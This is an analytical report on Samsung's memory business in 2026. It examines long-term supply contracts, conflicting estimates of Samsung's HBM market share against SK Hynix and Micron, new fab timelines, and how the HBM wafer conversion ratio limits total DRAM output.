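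Samsung's capacity in 2029 also depends partly on the contracts. 이 (2026), in *삼성전자, 메모리 '수주산업'으로 바꾼다…'70% 장기계약'으로*, reported that Samsung used to forecast demand and build factories in advance, but now signs long-term contracts and plans its investment around them. If more customers sign, Samsung can build more, so a new customer may still find capacity in 2029 even if a high share is booked today.

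### Whether the orders will hold

Buyers have a reason to exaggerate their needs during a shortage. A company that needs 100 units and expects to receive half of what it requests may ask for 200, or order 100 from each of two suppliers. When supply improves, it cancels the excess. Other buyers do the same at about the same time, so the seller loses orders just when it can no longer replace them.

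Long-term contracts have not always prevented this. Kim and Song (2026), in *Five-Year Memory Chip Contract to Boost Revenue Stability*, recall that large technology companies rushed to sign such contracts for server memory in 2017 and 2018. In the second half of 2018 they began to use up their stocks, deliveries under the contracts fell behind, and memory prices dropped sharply in 2019. The processor company AMD was bound to buy a minimum quantity of wafers from the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, but the PC market weakened in 2012 and AMD no longer needed them all. AMD paid $320 million to be released from part of the obligation.

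Kim and Song expect companies to renegotiate today's memory contracts too if AI demand weakens. Samsung could hardly demand full damages from its largest customers without risking their next orders. It would more likely accept later deliveries, lower prices or a share of the loss. Lee Jong-hwan, a professor of semiconductor engineering whom they interviewed, considers five-year contracts too long and suggests two or three years.

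In 2005, however, Apple agreed to pay five flash-memory makers, including Samsung, $1.25 billion in advance. The deal secured the memory Apple needed for the iPod. Memory makers have also strengthened their contracts since 2018. Micron uses "take-or-pay" terms, which require customers to pay for the agreed volume even if they do not use it. Samsung has described prepayments, not take-or-pay, as its way of making customers keep their commitments.

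How well a prepayment holds a customer to a contract depends on its size. Suppose a customer has agreed to pay at least 100 for a unit of memory and has deposited 15, which Samsung keeps if the customer withdraws. If the market price falls to 90, withdrawing costs 105 (the lost 15 plus 90 for a replacement), so the customer stays. If the price falls to 70, withdrawing costs 85, so the customer has a reason to leave or demand a lower price. A customer that no longer needs the memory would save even more by withdrawing, unless it could resell what it bought. Samsung has not disclosed how large the deposits are or when it may keep them, so the claim that its LTAs are binding is hard to assess. The contracts would probably survive a mild fall in prices but not a collapse in AI spending.

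The HBM deals for 2027 are safer than the later years of the LTAs, mainly because they end sooner. Deliveries start about two months after Samsung's announcement, and buyers have to order HBM to match accelerators they are already preparing to build. AI spending would have to fall before the end of 2027 to cause large cancellations. The requests for additional HBM are much weaker evidence of demand, because a customer can ask for more without agreeing to a price.

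## Samsung's position in high-bandwidth memory

Samsung had a third of the HBM market by revenue in the second quarter of 2026, up from 15% a year earlier, while SK Hynix had half. Analysts disagree about whether Samsung took the lead in the third quarter. One estimate puts it ahead, but Samsung was more likely still second. Its share matters to buyers because it shows how much of the world's HBM became unavailable when Samsung sold out.

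### Why market shares disagree

A maker's share of the HBM market is its sales divided by all makers' sales in the same period. Published shares differ mainly because analysts count different things.

Some market share estimates count revenue and others count bits. Suppose maker A sells 100 million gigabits, half of it HBM4 at $4 per gigabit and half HBM3E at $2, while maker B sells 120 million gigabits of HBM3E at $2. Maker A then has 45% of the bits but 56% of the revenue. The $4 price is realistic, as TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites an October 2026 note in which MS Hwang, research director at the market research firm Counterpoint, described HBM4 as heading toward that price.

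Samsung's share also depends on the period measured, because shares have been changing quickly. Its quarterly share averaged about 25% over the year to June 2026 but was 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

A company can also lead in HBM4 while trailing in HBM as a whole, and news reports don't always distinguish the two. In November 2026, Counterpoint forecast that Samsung would take the lead in 2027. Le Monde Informatique's *Le chiffre d'affaires mondial de la DRAM bondit de 369 %* (2026) mentions Samsung's HBM4 and then applies the forecast to "ce segment" (this segment), which could mean HBM4 alone. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) covers the same report and applies the forecast to the whole HBM market.

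Samsung's share of a single customer's orders can differ from its share of the market. In October 2025, when Samsung had less than a quarter of the whole HBM market, the Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Reclaims 'No.1 Spot in Memory Market' from SK Hynix* described the company as virtually the only supplier of twelve-layer HBM3E to AMD, which makes AI accelerators.

Even Counterpoint Research's estimates of SK Hynix's share in the third quarter of 2025 vary. Its *SK hynix tops DRAM market for three consecutive quarters* gives 58%, Lapedus's *SK Hynix’ Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM* quotes 57% from Counterpoint, and the firm's current table gives 56%. A difference of one or two points between estimates therefore means very little.

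### How Samsung fell behind

Samsung fell behind in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because Nvidia, the leading maker of AI accelerators, took a long time to accept its HBM3E. Meanwhile, SK Hynix became Nvidia's main partner. According to Counterpoint's analysis in TweakTown's *SK hynix beats Samsung as the world's biggest memory chip supplier*, the two companies' memory profits began to diverge in the first half of 2024, as SK Hynix's rose and Samsung's fell.

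It is less certain what was wrong with the chips. Reuters reported in May 2024, citing people briefed on the matter, that Samsung's HBM had failed Nvidia's tests because of heat and power consumption. Samsung denied this. Samsung also had yield problems with HBM3E, but a low yield makes each working stack more expensive and doesn't explain why a customer would refuse the working ones. AMD was buying Samsung's twelve-layer HBM3E, so the product was usable. The problem may have been Nvidia's particular requirements, such as the speed or temperature at which the memory had to run.

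Samsung's share of HBM shipments dropped sharply from more than 40%, according to SemiMedia's *SK Hynix overtakes Samsung in memory revenue amid AI-driven HBM demand* (2025). SemiMedia's *Samsung set to capture over 30% of HBM market share in 2025* (2025) cites Counterpoint figures that put Samsung at 17% in the second quarter of 2025, against 62% for SK Hynix and 21% for Micron. Counterpoint's current table gives Samsung 15% of revenue for that quarter. Counterpoint may have revised its figure, or the 17% may be a share of shipments.

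In the same quarter, SK Hynix's total memory revenue, including NAND, also passed Samsung's for the first time, at 21.8 trillion won against 21.2 trillion. Its lead in profit was larger. Blocks and Files calculated in *Samsung sees HBM-driven memory revenue peak* that SK Hynix earned 80% more than Samsung's semiconductor division in the third quarter of 2025, on 26% less revenue, and attributed this largely to HBM. The comparison is rough because it uses net profit for SK Hynix and operating profit for the Samsung division, which also includes the foundry.

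### The recovery in 2025 and 2026

Counterpoint analyst Jeongku Choi thought Samsung's HBM sales had reached their lowest point in the first quarter of 2025. To win back market share, he said, Samsung needed more customers for HBM3E and had to pass Nvidia's tests.

On 30 October 2025, Samsung reported that it was mass-producing HBM3E and selling it to all its customers. Financial News' *"Thank You, Memory" Samsung Electronics Achieves Highest-Ever Quarterly Revenue* (2025) named Nvidia among the buyers. Samsung had also sent HBM4 samples to every customer that had asked for them.

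The table shows each maker's share of HBM revenue, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The last row adds up to 101% because of rounding.

| Quarter | Samsung | SK Hynix | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 15% | 64% | 21% |
| July to September 2025 | 23% | 56% | 21% |
| October to December 2025 | 22% | 57% | 21% |
| January to March 2026 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
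| April to June 2026 | 33% | 50% | 18% |

Samsung's share rose sharply twice and held steady in between. Figures from another research firm, China Flash Market, support the jump in the third quarter of 2025. The firm estimated that Samsung's HBM shipments, measured in bits, grew 85% from the previous quarter, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Reclaims Top Spot in Global DRAM Market with 34.8% Share*. If HBM prices were stable, that growth would be consistent with Counterpoint's share figures, given that the market expanded by about 20% that quarter.

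The standstill is more surprising because it came just after Samsung announced that all its customers were buying HBM3E. Passing Nvidia's tests let Samsung compete for orders but didn't guarantee it many, and SK Hynix had been supplying Nvidia for much longer. HBM3E was also getting cheaper, which, along with delays to HBM4, lowered the average price of HBM from the year before, according to Counterpoint in ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*.

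Samsung began mass shipments of HBM4 in February 2026, so at least one customer had probably qualified the product by then. Early volumes were modest. Counterpoint Research noted that HBM3E still accounted for most of the industry's HBM revenue in the second quarter and that HBM4 shipments would become visible only in the second half of the year.

SK Hynix's difficulties also helped Samsung. In June, TrendForce reported that SK Hynix had trouble aligning the data signals in its HBM4, which delayed the chip's qualification and pushed full mass production into the third quarter. SK Hynix moved some of the idle capacity to conventional server DRAM and low-power DRAM. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) recounts this and adds that Nvidia had adjusted the production schedule of its new accelerator, Rubin, which uses HBM4. In the second quarter, SK Hynix lost eight percentage points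 of market share and Samsung gained twelve.

Two years earlier, Samsung had been the company waiting for qualification. The reversal suggests that a maker's lead in one generation of HBM gives it limited protection in the next, because each generation has to pass the customer's tests.

### Samsung's share in the third quarter of 2026

Samsung more than tripled its HBM4 sales, to about 60% of its HBM revenue. On the October call, it said its share of the HBM market had caught up with its share of the DRAM market, a goal it had set for the second half of the year. It also said the yield of its HBM4 base die was among the best in its foundry's history, even though mass production was at an early stage.

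Samsung's HBM4 sales tripled, but the investment bank Bernstein estimates that its total HBM revenue rose by only 33%, to $8.7 billion. If sales of older HBM had stayed level, the total would have risen by at least two-thirds. On Bernstein's estimate, HBM4 brought in about $5.2 billion and older HBM $3.5 billion. Older HBM must have brought in at least $4.8 billion in the second quarter, so its revenue fell by more than a quarter. Much of the new HBM4 revenue therefore replaced revenue from HBM3E.

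Growth of 33% in one quarter is still fast, though some analysts had hoped for more. Bernstein's figure of $8.7 billion was about 10% below its previous forecast. After Samsung's second-quarter results, analysts raised their forecasts of its HBM revenue by 15.5% for the third quarter and 22.8% for the year, according to Kyal (2026), writing for the financial data service Visible Alpha.

Samsung's share of DRAM revenue can be used to quantify its claim about its market share. *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026) reports that TrendForce put Samsung's DRAM share at 37.8% in the third quarter. Counterpoint put it at 38%. If Samsung had 38% of HBM revenue too, SK Hynix and Micron shared the other 62%. Micron's share had been between 18% and 21% for the previous five quarters. If it stayed in that range, SK Hynix had 41% to 44% and was still first.

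Bernstein, by contrast, estimated SK Hynix's HBM revenue at $7.6 billion, which would put Samsung ahead for the first time in the current HBM boom. Bernstein used South Korea's regional export statistics, estimating Samsung's sales from exports from South Chungcheong, where Samsung packages its HBM, and SK Hynix's from those of North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi.

Export statistics are official and appear before the companies' results, but they record when goods leave the country, which can be in a different quarter from the sale. SK Hynix appears to have shipped a lot late in the third quarter. HBM exports from its regions almost doubled from August to September, while those from Samsung's region were 11% lower in September than in June. If some of SK Hynix's September exports counted as sales only in October, its third-quarter revenue would not match its exports.

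In the same data, Samsung's September exports were worth about four times as much per kilogram as SK Hynix's. Bernstein read this as a sign that Samsung was selling more of the expensive HBM4. 권 points out that this does not mean Samsung's HBM cost four times as much, because the figure also depends on the mix of products.

Bernstein and Counterpoint disagree more about where Samsung stood in the second quarter than about the trend. Bernstein's growth rates imply that Samsung had almost caught up by then, with about $6.5 billion against SK Hynix's $6.8 billion. Counterpoint gives Samsung a 33% share for that quarter and SK Hynix 50%. If Counterpoint is right about the second quarter and Bernstein is right about growth in the third, Samsung was still well behind in the third quarter.

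The table compares the possibilities. Its figures for Bernstein's estimate and Samsung's claim are based on the assumption that Micron kept the 18% it had in the second quarter. Those for the combined estimate are based on the assumption that Micron's HBM revenue grew by 10.4%, as TrendForce reported for its total DRAM revenue.

| Basis for the third quarter of 2026 | Samsung | SK Hynix | Micron |
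|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein's revenue estimates | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| Samsung's claim to match its DRAM share | 38% | 44% | 18% |
| Counterpoint's second-quarter shares with Bernstein's growth rates | 37% | 47% | 17% |

Samsung was probably second in the third quarter, with a share in the high thirties. Its own statement is the best reason to doubt that it was first. If Samsung had just overtaken its main rival, it would have wanted investors to know, yet it claimed only that its HBM share had matched its DRAM share. That claim also agrees closely with the combined estimate, which does not use it.

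On the evening of the call, 반 (2026), in *삼성도 HBM 1년치 완판… 고성능 메모리 ‘초격차’ 달린다 [뉴스 투데이]*, wrote that Samsung was still second in HBM and aimed to become the leader. This is weak evidence about the third quarter, because the latest shares Counterpoint had published by then were for the second quarter.

Samsung was very probably ahead in HBM4 alone. On Bernstein's figures, SK Hynix would have needed HBM4 to make up more than two-thirds of its HBM revenue to match Samsung's $5.2 billion, in the quarter when it was starting full mass production. If SK Hynix's HBM revenue was as high as Counterpoint's market shares suggest, HBM4 would still have had to make up almost half of it.

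The claim about yield is harder to use because 권's report of the call gives no percentage, and a record yield for Samsung's foundry may not be high by its competitors' standards. Even with a high base die yield, Samsung could lose many stacks to faults in the DRAM or the bonding.

### Whether Samsung will lead in 2027

Several analysts expect Samsung to lead the HBM market in 2027. Counterpoint bases its forecast on customers' favourable response to Samsung's HBM4. UBS forecasts that Samsung will have 41% of HBM shipments, measured in bits, and SK Hynix 39%, which leaves 20% for Micron. In *Samsung could become HBM market share leader in 2027*, Chen (2026) reported similar expectations in June from market watchers, who thought Samsung would make more of the 1c DRAM used in its HBM4 and charge more for HBM4.

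Counterpoint's earlier forecast for Samsung has held up well so far. In September 2025, when Samsung's latest published share was 17%, the firm predicted that it would exceed 30% in 2026. Samsung averaged 27% over the first two quarters, so it needs about 33% in the second half to reach a simple average of 30%. All the third-quarter estimates are higher than that.

Predicting that Samsung will take first place is riskier than predicting its growth, because Samsung and SK Hynix are so close. UBS expects Samsung to overtake SK Hynix in bits shipped, but SK Hynix would keep its lead if it shipped just over 5% more than UBS expects and Samsung shipped what UBS expects. A few months' delay in qualifying a product could change either company's shipments by more than that.

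SK Hynix has also begun to recover. Its trouble with HBM4 only delayed mass production, and September's surge in exports may show that the delay was ending. Samsung's recent gains came partly from weaker competition in HBM4. Samsung will probably keep some of those gains because it has already settled its 2027 sales, but it cannot count on another delay at SK Hynix.

Nvidia's orders are another reason for caution. Borecraft's *The HBM4E sampling race obscures who actually holds Rubin*, a blog post drafted with AI assistance, reports that TrendForce expected in January 2026 that SK Hynix would supply about two-thirds of Nvidia's HBM4. The post argues that SK Hynix earned this share by delivering reliably over three generations of HBM, which Samsung has yet to do. TrendForce's estimate predates SK Hynix's qualification trouble, so Samsung's share has probably grown since. But if SK Hynix still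 has most of Nvidia's HBM4 business, Samsung will need large sales to other accelerator makers to outsell it.

Nvidia's schedule for Rubin could help either Samsung or SK Hynix. If Nvidia builds Rubin more slowly than planned, it will need less HBM4 for a time, which would hurt Samsung more because HBM4 already makes up 60% of its HBM revenue. SK Hynix probably still sells proportionally more HBM3E, which goes into other accelerators. If Nvidia speeds up production, the company with more qualified HBM4 ready to ship will benefit, and in late 2026 that was probably Samsung.

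HBM4E will mainly affect the second half of 2027. Samsung sent samples to customers in May 2026, and Borecraft cites press reports that these were the industry's first and that SK Hynix was preparing its own for Nvidia in June. A few weeks' lead in sampling matters little by itself. Samsung had supplied HBM4 samples to every interested customer by October 2025, but HBM4 became its main HBM product only in the third quarter of 2026. SK Hynix's experience with HBM4 also shows how much can go wrong between sampling and volume deliveries. Qualification dates for HBM4E will be a better guide to how suppliers rank in 2027 than sampling dates.

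Micron is unlikely to take first place, but it could affect whether Samsung or SK Hynix does. UBS expects Micron's share to stay about the same, so Samsung's forecast gains would come almost entirely from SK Hynix. If Micron gained share with its HBM4 or HBM4E, the effect on the ranking would depend on which of the two lost orders to it.

Which company leads could also depend on whether market share is measured in bits or revenue. UBS forecasts share in bits, and a lead of two percentage points could disappear in revenue if SK Hynix got better prices. In 2026, Samsung had the advantage of selling a larger proportion of expensive HBM4, but that advantage should shrink in 2027 as SK Hynix sells more HBM4 too.

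When buyers will take all the HBM a company can make, its share depends mainly on how much it decides to produce and how many of its stacks work. Samsung has more room to expand than SK Hynix because its DRAM business is larger. TrendForce put Samsung's third-quarter DRAM revenue at $72.8 billion and SK Hynix's at $55.3 billion. Samsung could probably take the lead in HBM, measured in bits, by moving more wafers to it, provided it has enough equipment to stack and package the extra chips.

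Samsung may not want first place in HBM. As long as conventional DRAM earns more per wafer, Samsung could take the lead and make less money than if it had stayed second. Bernstein estimates that HBM brought in only about 12% of Samsung's DRAM revenue in the third quarter and about 14% of SK Hynix's, down from the 40% that Counterpoint Research reported for SK Hynix in the same quarter of 2025. HBM revenue across the industry nearly doubled over that year, but revenue from conventional DRAM grew much faster because its price rose steeply. SK Hynix's strength in HBM held back its growth, and its share of the whole DRAM market fell from 39% in the second quarter of 2025 to 25% a year later.

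## Why more memory cannot be made quickly

Samsung expects the industry to invest much more in 2027 than in 2026, but doubts that the money will produce much extra memory in 2028. Its reasoning on the October call, which 권 quotes, comes down to three claims:

- Building a factory and getting wafers out of it takes so long that extra investment in 2027 can hardly raise bit output in 2028.
- HBM takes more wafer area per bit than conventional DRAM.
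- HBM4E and HBM5 will have larger dies and many more layers of metal wiring than earlier generations, so HBM's extra need for wafers will grow.

Samsung concluded that physical limits on supply growth were unavoidable. Its argument also depends on makers putting a growing share of their wafers into HBM, an assumption Samsung did not state.

Micron forecasts that DRAM shipments, measured in bits, will still rise by a low-20s percentage in 2027 and again in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Sets 2027 DRAM and NAND Ramp Targets* (2026). At 22% a year, shipments in 2028 would be 49% higher than in 2026. Samsung's argument depends on whether makers could raise output far more than that by spending more.

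### From building site to wafers

Jaejune Kim said on the July call that a new factory takes more than three years from start to production, according to 华尔街见闻's transcript. He therefore saw little chance of a significant rise in new supply before 2028.

Builders first put up the factory's shell and fit it out with a cleanroom, a sealed space with filtered air, because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. They then add a heavy electrical supply and pipes for gases, water and chemicals. Engineers install and adjust the tools that print, etch and coat the wafers, run test wafers until enough chips work, and send samples to customers for qualification. The chipmaker then ramps up production by adding tools and starting more wafers each month.

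Samsung's fifth plant at Pyeongtaek (P5), south of Seoul, is partway through this sequence. *삼성 평택 5공장, 10조+α 반도체 장비 발주 임박* (권, 2026), in the Korean newspaper ETNews, reported that in July 2026 the frame was going up and Samsung was close to choosing the tool suppliers for the first production line. *삼성전자 평택 P5 '속도전'…건설 넘어 생산설비 발주 시동* (박, 2026) reported that suppliers won orders for cleanroom products in July, piping in September and electrical work in October. In early December the equipment maker STI announced a 96.5 billion won contract, which runs until 5 April 2027 and is probably for the system that feeds chemicals to the tools. Samsung has discussed moving in the main tools in May or June 2027, two months earlier than planned.

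The two accounts differ on when Samsung will order the tools. In July, ETNews expected orders of more than 10 trillion won soon, while 박 expects the main orders to begin only in April or May 2027. The project has probably not been delayed, since the date for installing the tools has been moved earlier. Samsung may have picked its suppliers long before placing the formal orders.

Tools that arrive in mid-2027 will need months of installation and test runs, and each DRAM wafer then takes roughly three months to process. Samsung could probably start selling memory from P5 in the first half of 2028, with full output coming later. It is also building a second factory, P5-2, to the same design, which saves time on planning and review.

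SK Hynix is a few months ahead at Yongin, also south of Seoul. It began ordering main tools for its first plant there in October 2026, and 박 expects them to start arriving in the first quarter of 2027. Micron planned to get its first wafers from a new plant in Idaho in mid-2027, according to its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025).

The table puts these plants beside later ones. The dates marked "probably" are estimates from the arrival of the tools.

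| Plant | Plan | First production |
|---|---|---|
| Micron, Idaho, first plant | Brought forward from the second half of 2027 | Mid-2027 |
| SK Hynix, Yongin, first plant | Tools from early 2027 | Probably late 2027 or early 2028 |
| Samsung, Pyeongtaek P5, first building | Tools in May or June 2027 | Probably first half of 2028 |
| Micron, Idaho, second plant | Construction from 2026 | By the end of 2028 |
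| Samsung, Yongin, first plant | Brought forward by one to two years | 2029 |
| Micron, New York, first plant | Construction from early 2026 | 2030 or later |
| Samsung and SK Hynix, Gwangju | Four plants within four years | About 2030 |

Micron plans on less than three years for its second Idaho plant and at least four for New York, so Kim's "more than three years" is a fair average. The date for Samsung's Yongin plant comes from unnamed industry sources in The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to bring forward opening of 1st Yongin chip plant* (2026). Even if that date is right, the plant will open too late to help in 2028.

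The Gwangju date is the least certain in the table. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to spend 800 trillion won on a cluster at a former military airport there. Chiang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK hynix race to make Gwangju memory hub operational* that industry experts call it a race against time. Land, power, water and skilled workers all have to be ready at the same time. Even P5, which is at an established site, needs a tunnel to carry power lines to the plant, a 111 billion won order that another contractor disclosed on the day of STI's announcement.

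### Money for buildings and money for tools

Samsung's claim about lead times is convincing for factories not yet started, because a building begun in 2027 will make no memory in 2028. But capital spending also pays for tools, which can go into existing cleanrooms.

In December 2025, Micron raised its planned investment for the fiscal year from $18 billion to about $20 billion, mainly to increase its 2026 supply of HBM and of DRAM made with its newest process. It evidently expected the extra spending to produce more memory within about a year.

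Samsung said on its October call that it would also secure cleanrooms in advance and move tools in as demand required. Extra spending in 2027 could therefore still raise output in 2028, until the finished cleanrooms are full. That may happen soon, since Micron said the industry needed more cleanroom space and that building it was taking longer in every region.

The tools may also arrive late. 东方财富网's summary of the October call lists equipment deliveries among the constraints on supply. SK Hynix and Samsung will be equipping large new plants in the first half of 2027, as Micron brings its Idaho plant into production. All three buy many of their tools from the same few suppliers. A production line needs every type of tool, so a delay to one can hold up the whole line.

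### What Samsung's 84.4 trillion won buys

Memory output is only loosely connected to capital spending, as Samsung's 2026 investment shows. The company plans to spend 84.4 trillion won, of which 76.8 trillion is for semiconductors, about 62% more than in 2025. Companywide investment reached 29 trillion won in the third quarter, 12.2 trillion more than in the second.

Samsung does not publish the share of its capital spending that goes to DRAM, but it expected to invest more in both memory and its foundry business than in 2025. The memory spending is for new plants and preparations for later years, while most of the foundry spending goes to Taylor, Texas.

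Samsung's Taylor site will not relieve the memory shortage because it is a foundry site, which makes chips under contract. Samsung has begun running the first plant's cleanroom and moving in tools (권), and it also plans a second plant there. *Samsung posts record $62 billion profit* (Kim, 2026) reports a goal of starting production at the second plant by 2030. It calls the plant only a "semiconductor fab" and attributes the plan to a memory executive, so readers could easily mistake it for a memory factory. *Samsung Electronics to break ground on 2nd fab in Taylor* (Nam, 2026) correctly identifies it as a foundry plant.

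Even the memory share of the 2026 budget will take time to raise output, because Samsung must pay for P5's buildings, pipes and power before the plant makes anything. Supply can therefore stay tight in 2027 despite record investment in 2026. For the same reason, some of the output of 2028 depends on money Samsung has already spent, whatever it invests in 2027.

### The conversion ratio

The conversion ratio is the wafer area needed for a bit of HBM divided by the area needed for a bit of conventional DRAM on the same generation of manufacturing process. At a ratio of 3, a wafer used for HBM yields a third as many bits as one used for server modules.

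Most of the published figures come from Micron. *HBM in two pages*, Silicon Almanac's compilation of industry data, traces its estimate of about 3 for HBM3E to June 2024. Micron repeated the figure in December 2025 and said the ratio increases with each generation. According to Otto (2026), in *Micron*, the company's head of operations, Manish Bhatia, put the ratio at more than 3 in May 2026. In August, Raghu Sreeramaneni, who designs HBM at Micron, again put it at roughly 3.

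Micron has a commercial interest in the claim, since a high ratio helps to justify high prices. But an estimate can also be worked out from TrendForce's figures. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) puts HBM at 18%, 22% and 30% of the three large makers' DRAM wafers at the end of 2025, 2026 and 2027, and at 8%, 9% and 13% of DRAM bits. If *h* is HBM's share of wafers and *b* its share of bits, the ratio is

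R = h(1 − b) ÷ b(1 − h)

For 2026 this gives 0.22 × 0.91 ÷ (0.09 × 0.78), or about 2.9. The result is 2.5 for 2025 and 2.9 for 2027.

These results support a ratio a little below 3, but they are weak evidence that it is rising. Rounding alone could put the 2026 ratio anywhere from 2.6 to 3.1. The wafer shares are also for the end of each year. If TrendForce's bit shares cover whole years, the ratio should use each year's average wafer share, which would make it about 2.5 in 2026 and 2.4 in 2027.

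### Why HBM needs more silicon

Most of the difference comes from the design of the die. A DRAM die is divided into banks, blocks of memory cells that can work at the same time. An HBM4 die has 256 banks and a DDR5 die has 32, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026). One HBM3E die can deliver 256 gigabytes per second, compared with about 8 for a DDR5 die. Moving that much data requires wide data paths, extra power wiring and vertical connections, which all take up area that can't be used to store data. Sreeramaneni said Micron could not close the gap without giving up performance, and that it would not do so.

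Faults add to the difference. The ratio has two parts:

R = (HBM die area per bit ÷ conventional die area per bit) × (conventional yield ÷ HBM yield)

HBM yield is the share of HBM dies that end up in a working stack. Micron has not broken its figure down in this way, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose an HBM die needs twice as much area per bit as a conventional die, and that 90% of conventional dies work but only 80% of HBM dies do. If 75% of the working HBM dies survive stacking, HBM yield is 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%. HBM then needs 2 × 0.90 ÷ 0.60 = 3 times as much wafer area per usable bit as conventional memory.

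Better manufacturing would lower the ratio. If die yield and stacking yield both rose to 85% in this example, HBM yield would be 72% and the ratio would fall to 2.5. A maker might therefore reduce the ratio within one generation of HBM and see it rise again with the next, when the process is new.

Micron also makes the base dies for its HBM4 in its own factories. If a base die is as large as a memory die, it adds about 8% to the silicon in a twelve-layer stack. Samsung gets its base dies from its foundry, so they use no DRAM wafers.

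### Whether HBM4E and HBM5 will make it worse

A larger die raises the conversion ratio only if its area grows faster than its capacity or if more dies fail. If a maker replaces a 24-gigabit die with a 32-gigabit die that has a third more area, the area per bit stays the same.

Larger dies fail more often because each has more room for a defect. If defects occur at random and 90% of the smaller dies work, about 87% of the larger ones will. That alone would raise the ratio by less than 4%. Going from twelve layers to sixteen would add a similar amount, assuming the 99% bonding yield from the earlier stacking example. For the ratio to reach 4, HBM4E or HBM5 would have to devote much more area to circuits that don't store data. This is plausible because they are meant to be faster, but Samsung gave no figures.

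Extra metal layers take no more area per bit, but each one requires more rounds of coating, patterning and polishing, so the same tools finish fewer wafers a month. If an HBM wafer needed 10% more tool time and HBM made up 30% of all wafers, the factory would produce about 3% fewer wafers in total. Samsung counted this effect in the rising conversion ratio, but it actually reduces the number of wafers.

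The ratio compares HBM with conventional DRAM made on the same process, so it can also rise without HBM output per wafer falling. If the ratio rises from 3 to 3.75 while a new process fits 25% more bits on every wafer, an HBM wafer produces as many bits as before. Micron will get some gain of this kind in 2027, when it moves to its 1-gamma process for HBM4E. Samsung already uses its 1c process for HBM4 and intends to use the next one for HBM5, so its HBM4E will probably get no such gain.

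Samsung is probably right that the ratio will rise, since Micron, a competitor with its own designs, also expects it to. How much it will rise is unknown, and Micron's figure has stayed close to 3 for more than two years.

### What the ratio does to total output

Suppose the industry has a fixed number of wafers, enough to make 100 units of memory if all of it were conventional DRAM. With a share *h* of the wafers on HBM and a conversion ratio *R*, total output is

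100 × (1 − h + h/R)

The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| HBM's share of wafers | Conversion ratio | Conventional DRAM | HBM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 80 | 6.7 | 86.7 |
| 20% | 4 | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| 30% | 3 | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| 30% | 4 | 70 | 7.5 | 77.5 |
| 40% | 4 | 60 | 10 | 70 |

Raising HBM's share from 20% to 30% at a ratio of 3 cuts total output from 86.7 to 80 units, or about 8%. The makers would need 8% more wafers, or 8% more bits per wafer, to restore the original output. If the ratio also rises to 4, output drops to 77.5 units.

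The ratio affects HBM output more than it affects the total. At a ratio of 3, the extra wafers raise HBM output by half, from 6.7 units to 10, but at a ratio of 4 they raise it only to 7.5. At the higher ratio, a maker that had promised 10 units would have to put 40% of its wafers into HBM, which would cut its conventional DRAM output from 80 units to 60.

The table also shows how much Samsung's argument depends on HBM's growing share. If the share stays at 20%, raising the ratio from 3 to 4 reduces total output by less than 2%.

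TrendForce's forecast for 2027 is close to the example. If high-bandwidth memory goes from 22% of wafers and 9% of bits to 30% and 13%, the same number of wafers would yield about 6% fewer bits in total and about 10% fewer bits of conventional DRAM. These figures exclude any gains from new factories or better processes.

### What could add memory before the end of 2028

Memory makers can add the most output by moving existing lines to a newer DRAM process. Smaller memory cells fit more bits on each wafer, and the maker needs no new building. Micron expected to ship about 20% more DRAM bits in 2026, mainly because of its 1-gamma process. Its next process, 1-delta, should raise bit density by a percentage in the mid-20s, but volume production starts only in the second half of 2027.

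If the industry made similar progress and moved an average of a third to a half of its wafers to such a process over 2028, total output would rise by 8% to 12.5%. The real gain would be a little smaller, because a line makes less while engineers convert it and newer processes usually involve more steps. But some makers will still be finishing the move to the current generation, which would add to the gain.

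Yields can improve quickly. Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) reported that 1-gamma had reached mature yields 50% faster than the previous process. Bhatia said in May 2026 that HBM4 yields were ahead of expectations and that output was growing about twice as fast as it had for twelve-layer HBM3E. This could matter a lot to buyers of AI accelerators, since 10% more working stacks means 10% more HBM from the same wafers. But that gain would raise total memory output by just over 1%, because HBM will make up only about 13% of bits in 2027.

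Makers can also convert NAND lines to DRAM. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* reports that they are repurposing NAND facilities and adding equipment for through-silicon vias. These buildings already have a cleanroom, power and pipes, which saves much of the construction time, but DRAM needs different tools, so makers still have to wait for deliveries. NAND is also scarce, and Samsung reported many additional requests for it in the autumn of 2026. TrendForce's summary doesn't include the volume of conversions. If they added 2% to the industry's DRAM wafers by 2028, they would add about 2% to its bits.

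The availability of older DRAM lines is limited because cars and industrial machines still use the previous generations, DDR4 and LPDDR4. In December 2025, Micron reported strong demand for both and was investing in its plant in Manassas, Virginia, to keep supplying them.

Moving wafers between HBM and conventional DRAM is faster than any of these, and SK Hynix did it in 2026 when its HBM4 was late. But it gives one group of buyers more memory by leaving another with less. If a bit of HBM takes three times the wafer area of a bit of conventional DRAM, cutting HBM from 30% of the industry's wafers to 22% would raise total DRAM output by about 7% but reduce HBM output by 27%. Raising HBM output by 10% from the same starting point would take another 3% of all wafers and reduce conventional DRAM output by about 4%.

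A move toward HBM also requires spare stacking and packaging capacity. Samsung broke ground on a new HBM packaging line in Asan on 12 November 2026 and plans to open it in June 2028, a year earlier than first scheduled (Lee, 2026, *Samsung Electronics breaks ground on new HBM packaging facility in Asan*). The line therefore cannot add to supply before the second half of 2028. Micron expected a packaging plant in Singapore to add meaningfully to its HBM supply in 2027. Samsung's project should take about nineteen months, roughly half Kim's estimate for a chip factory, so packaging is the easier limit to remove if a maker plans ahead.

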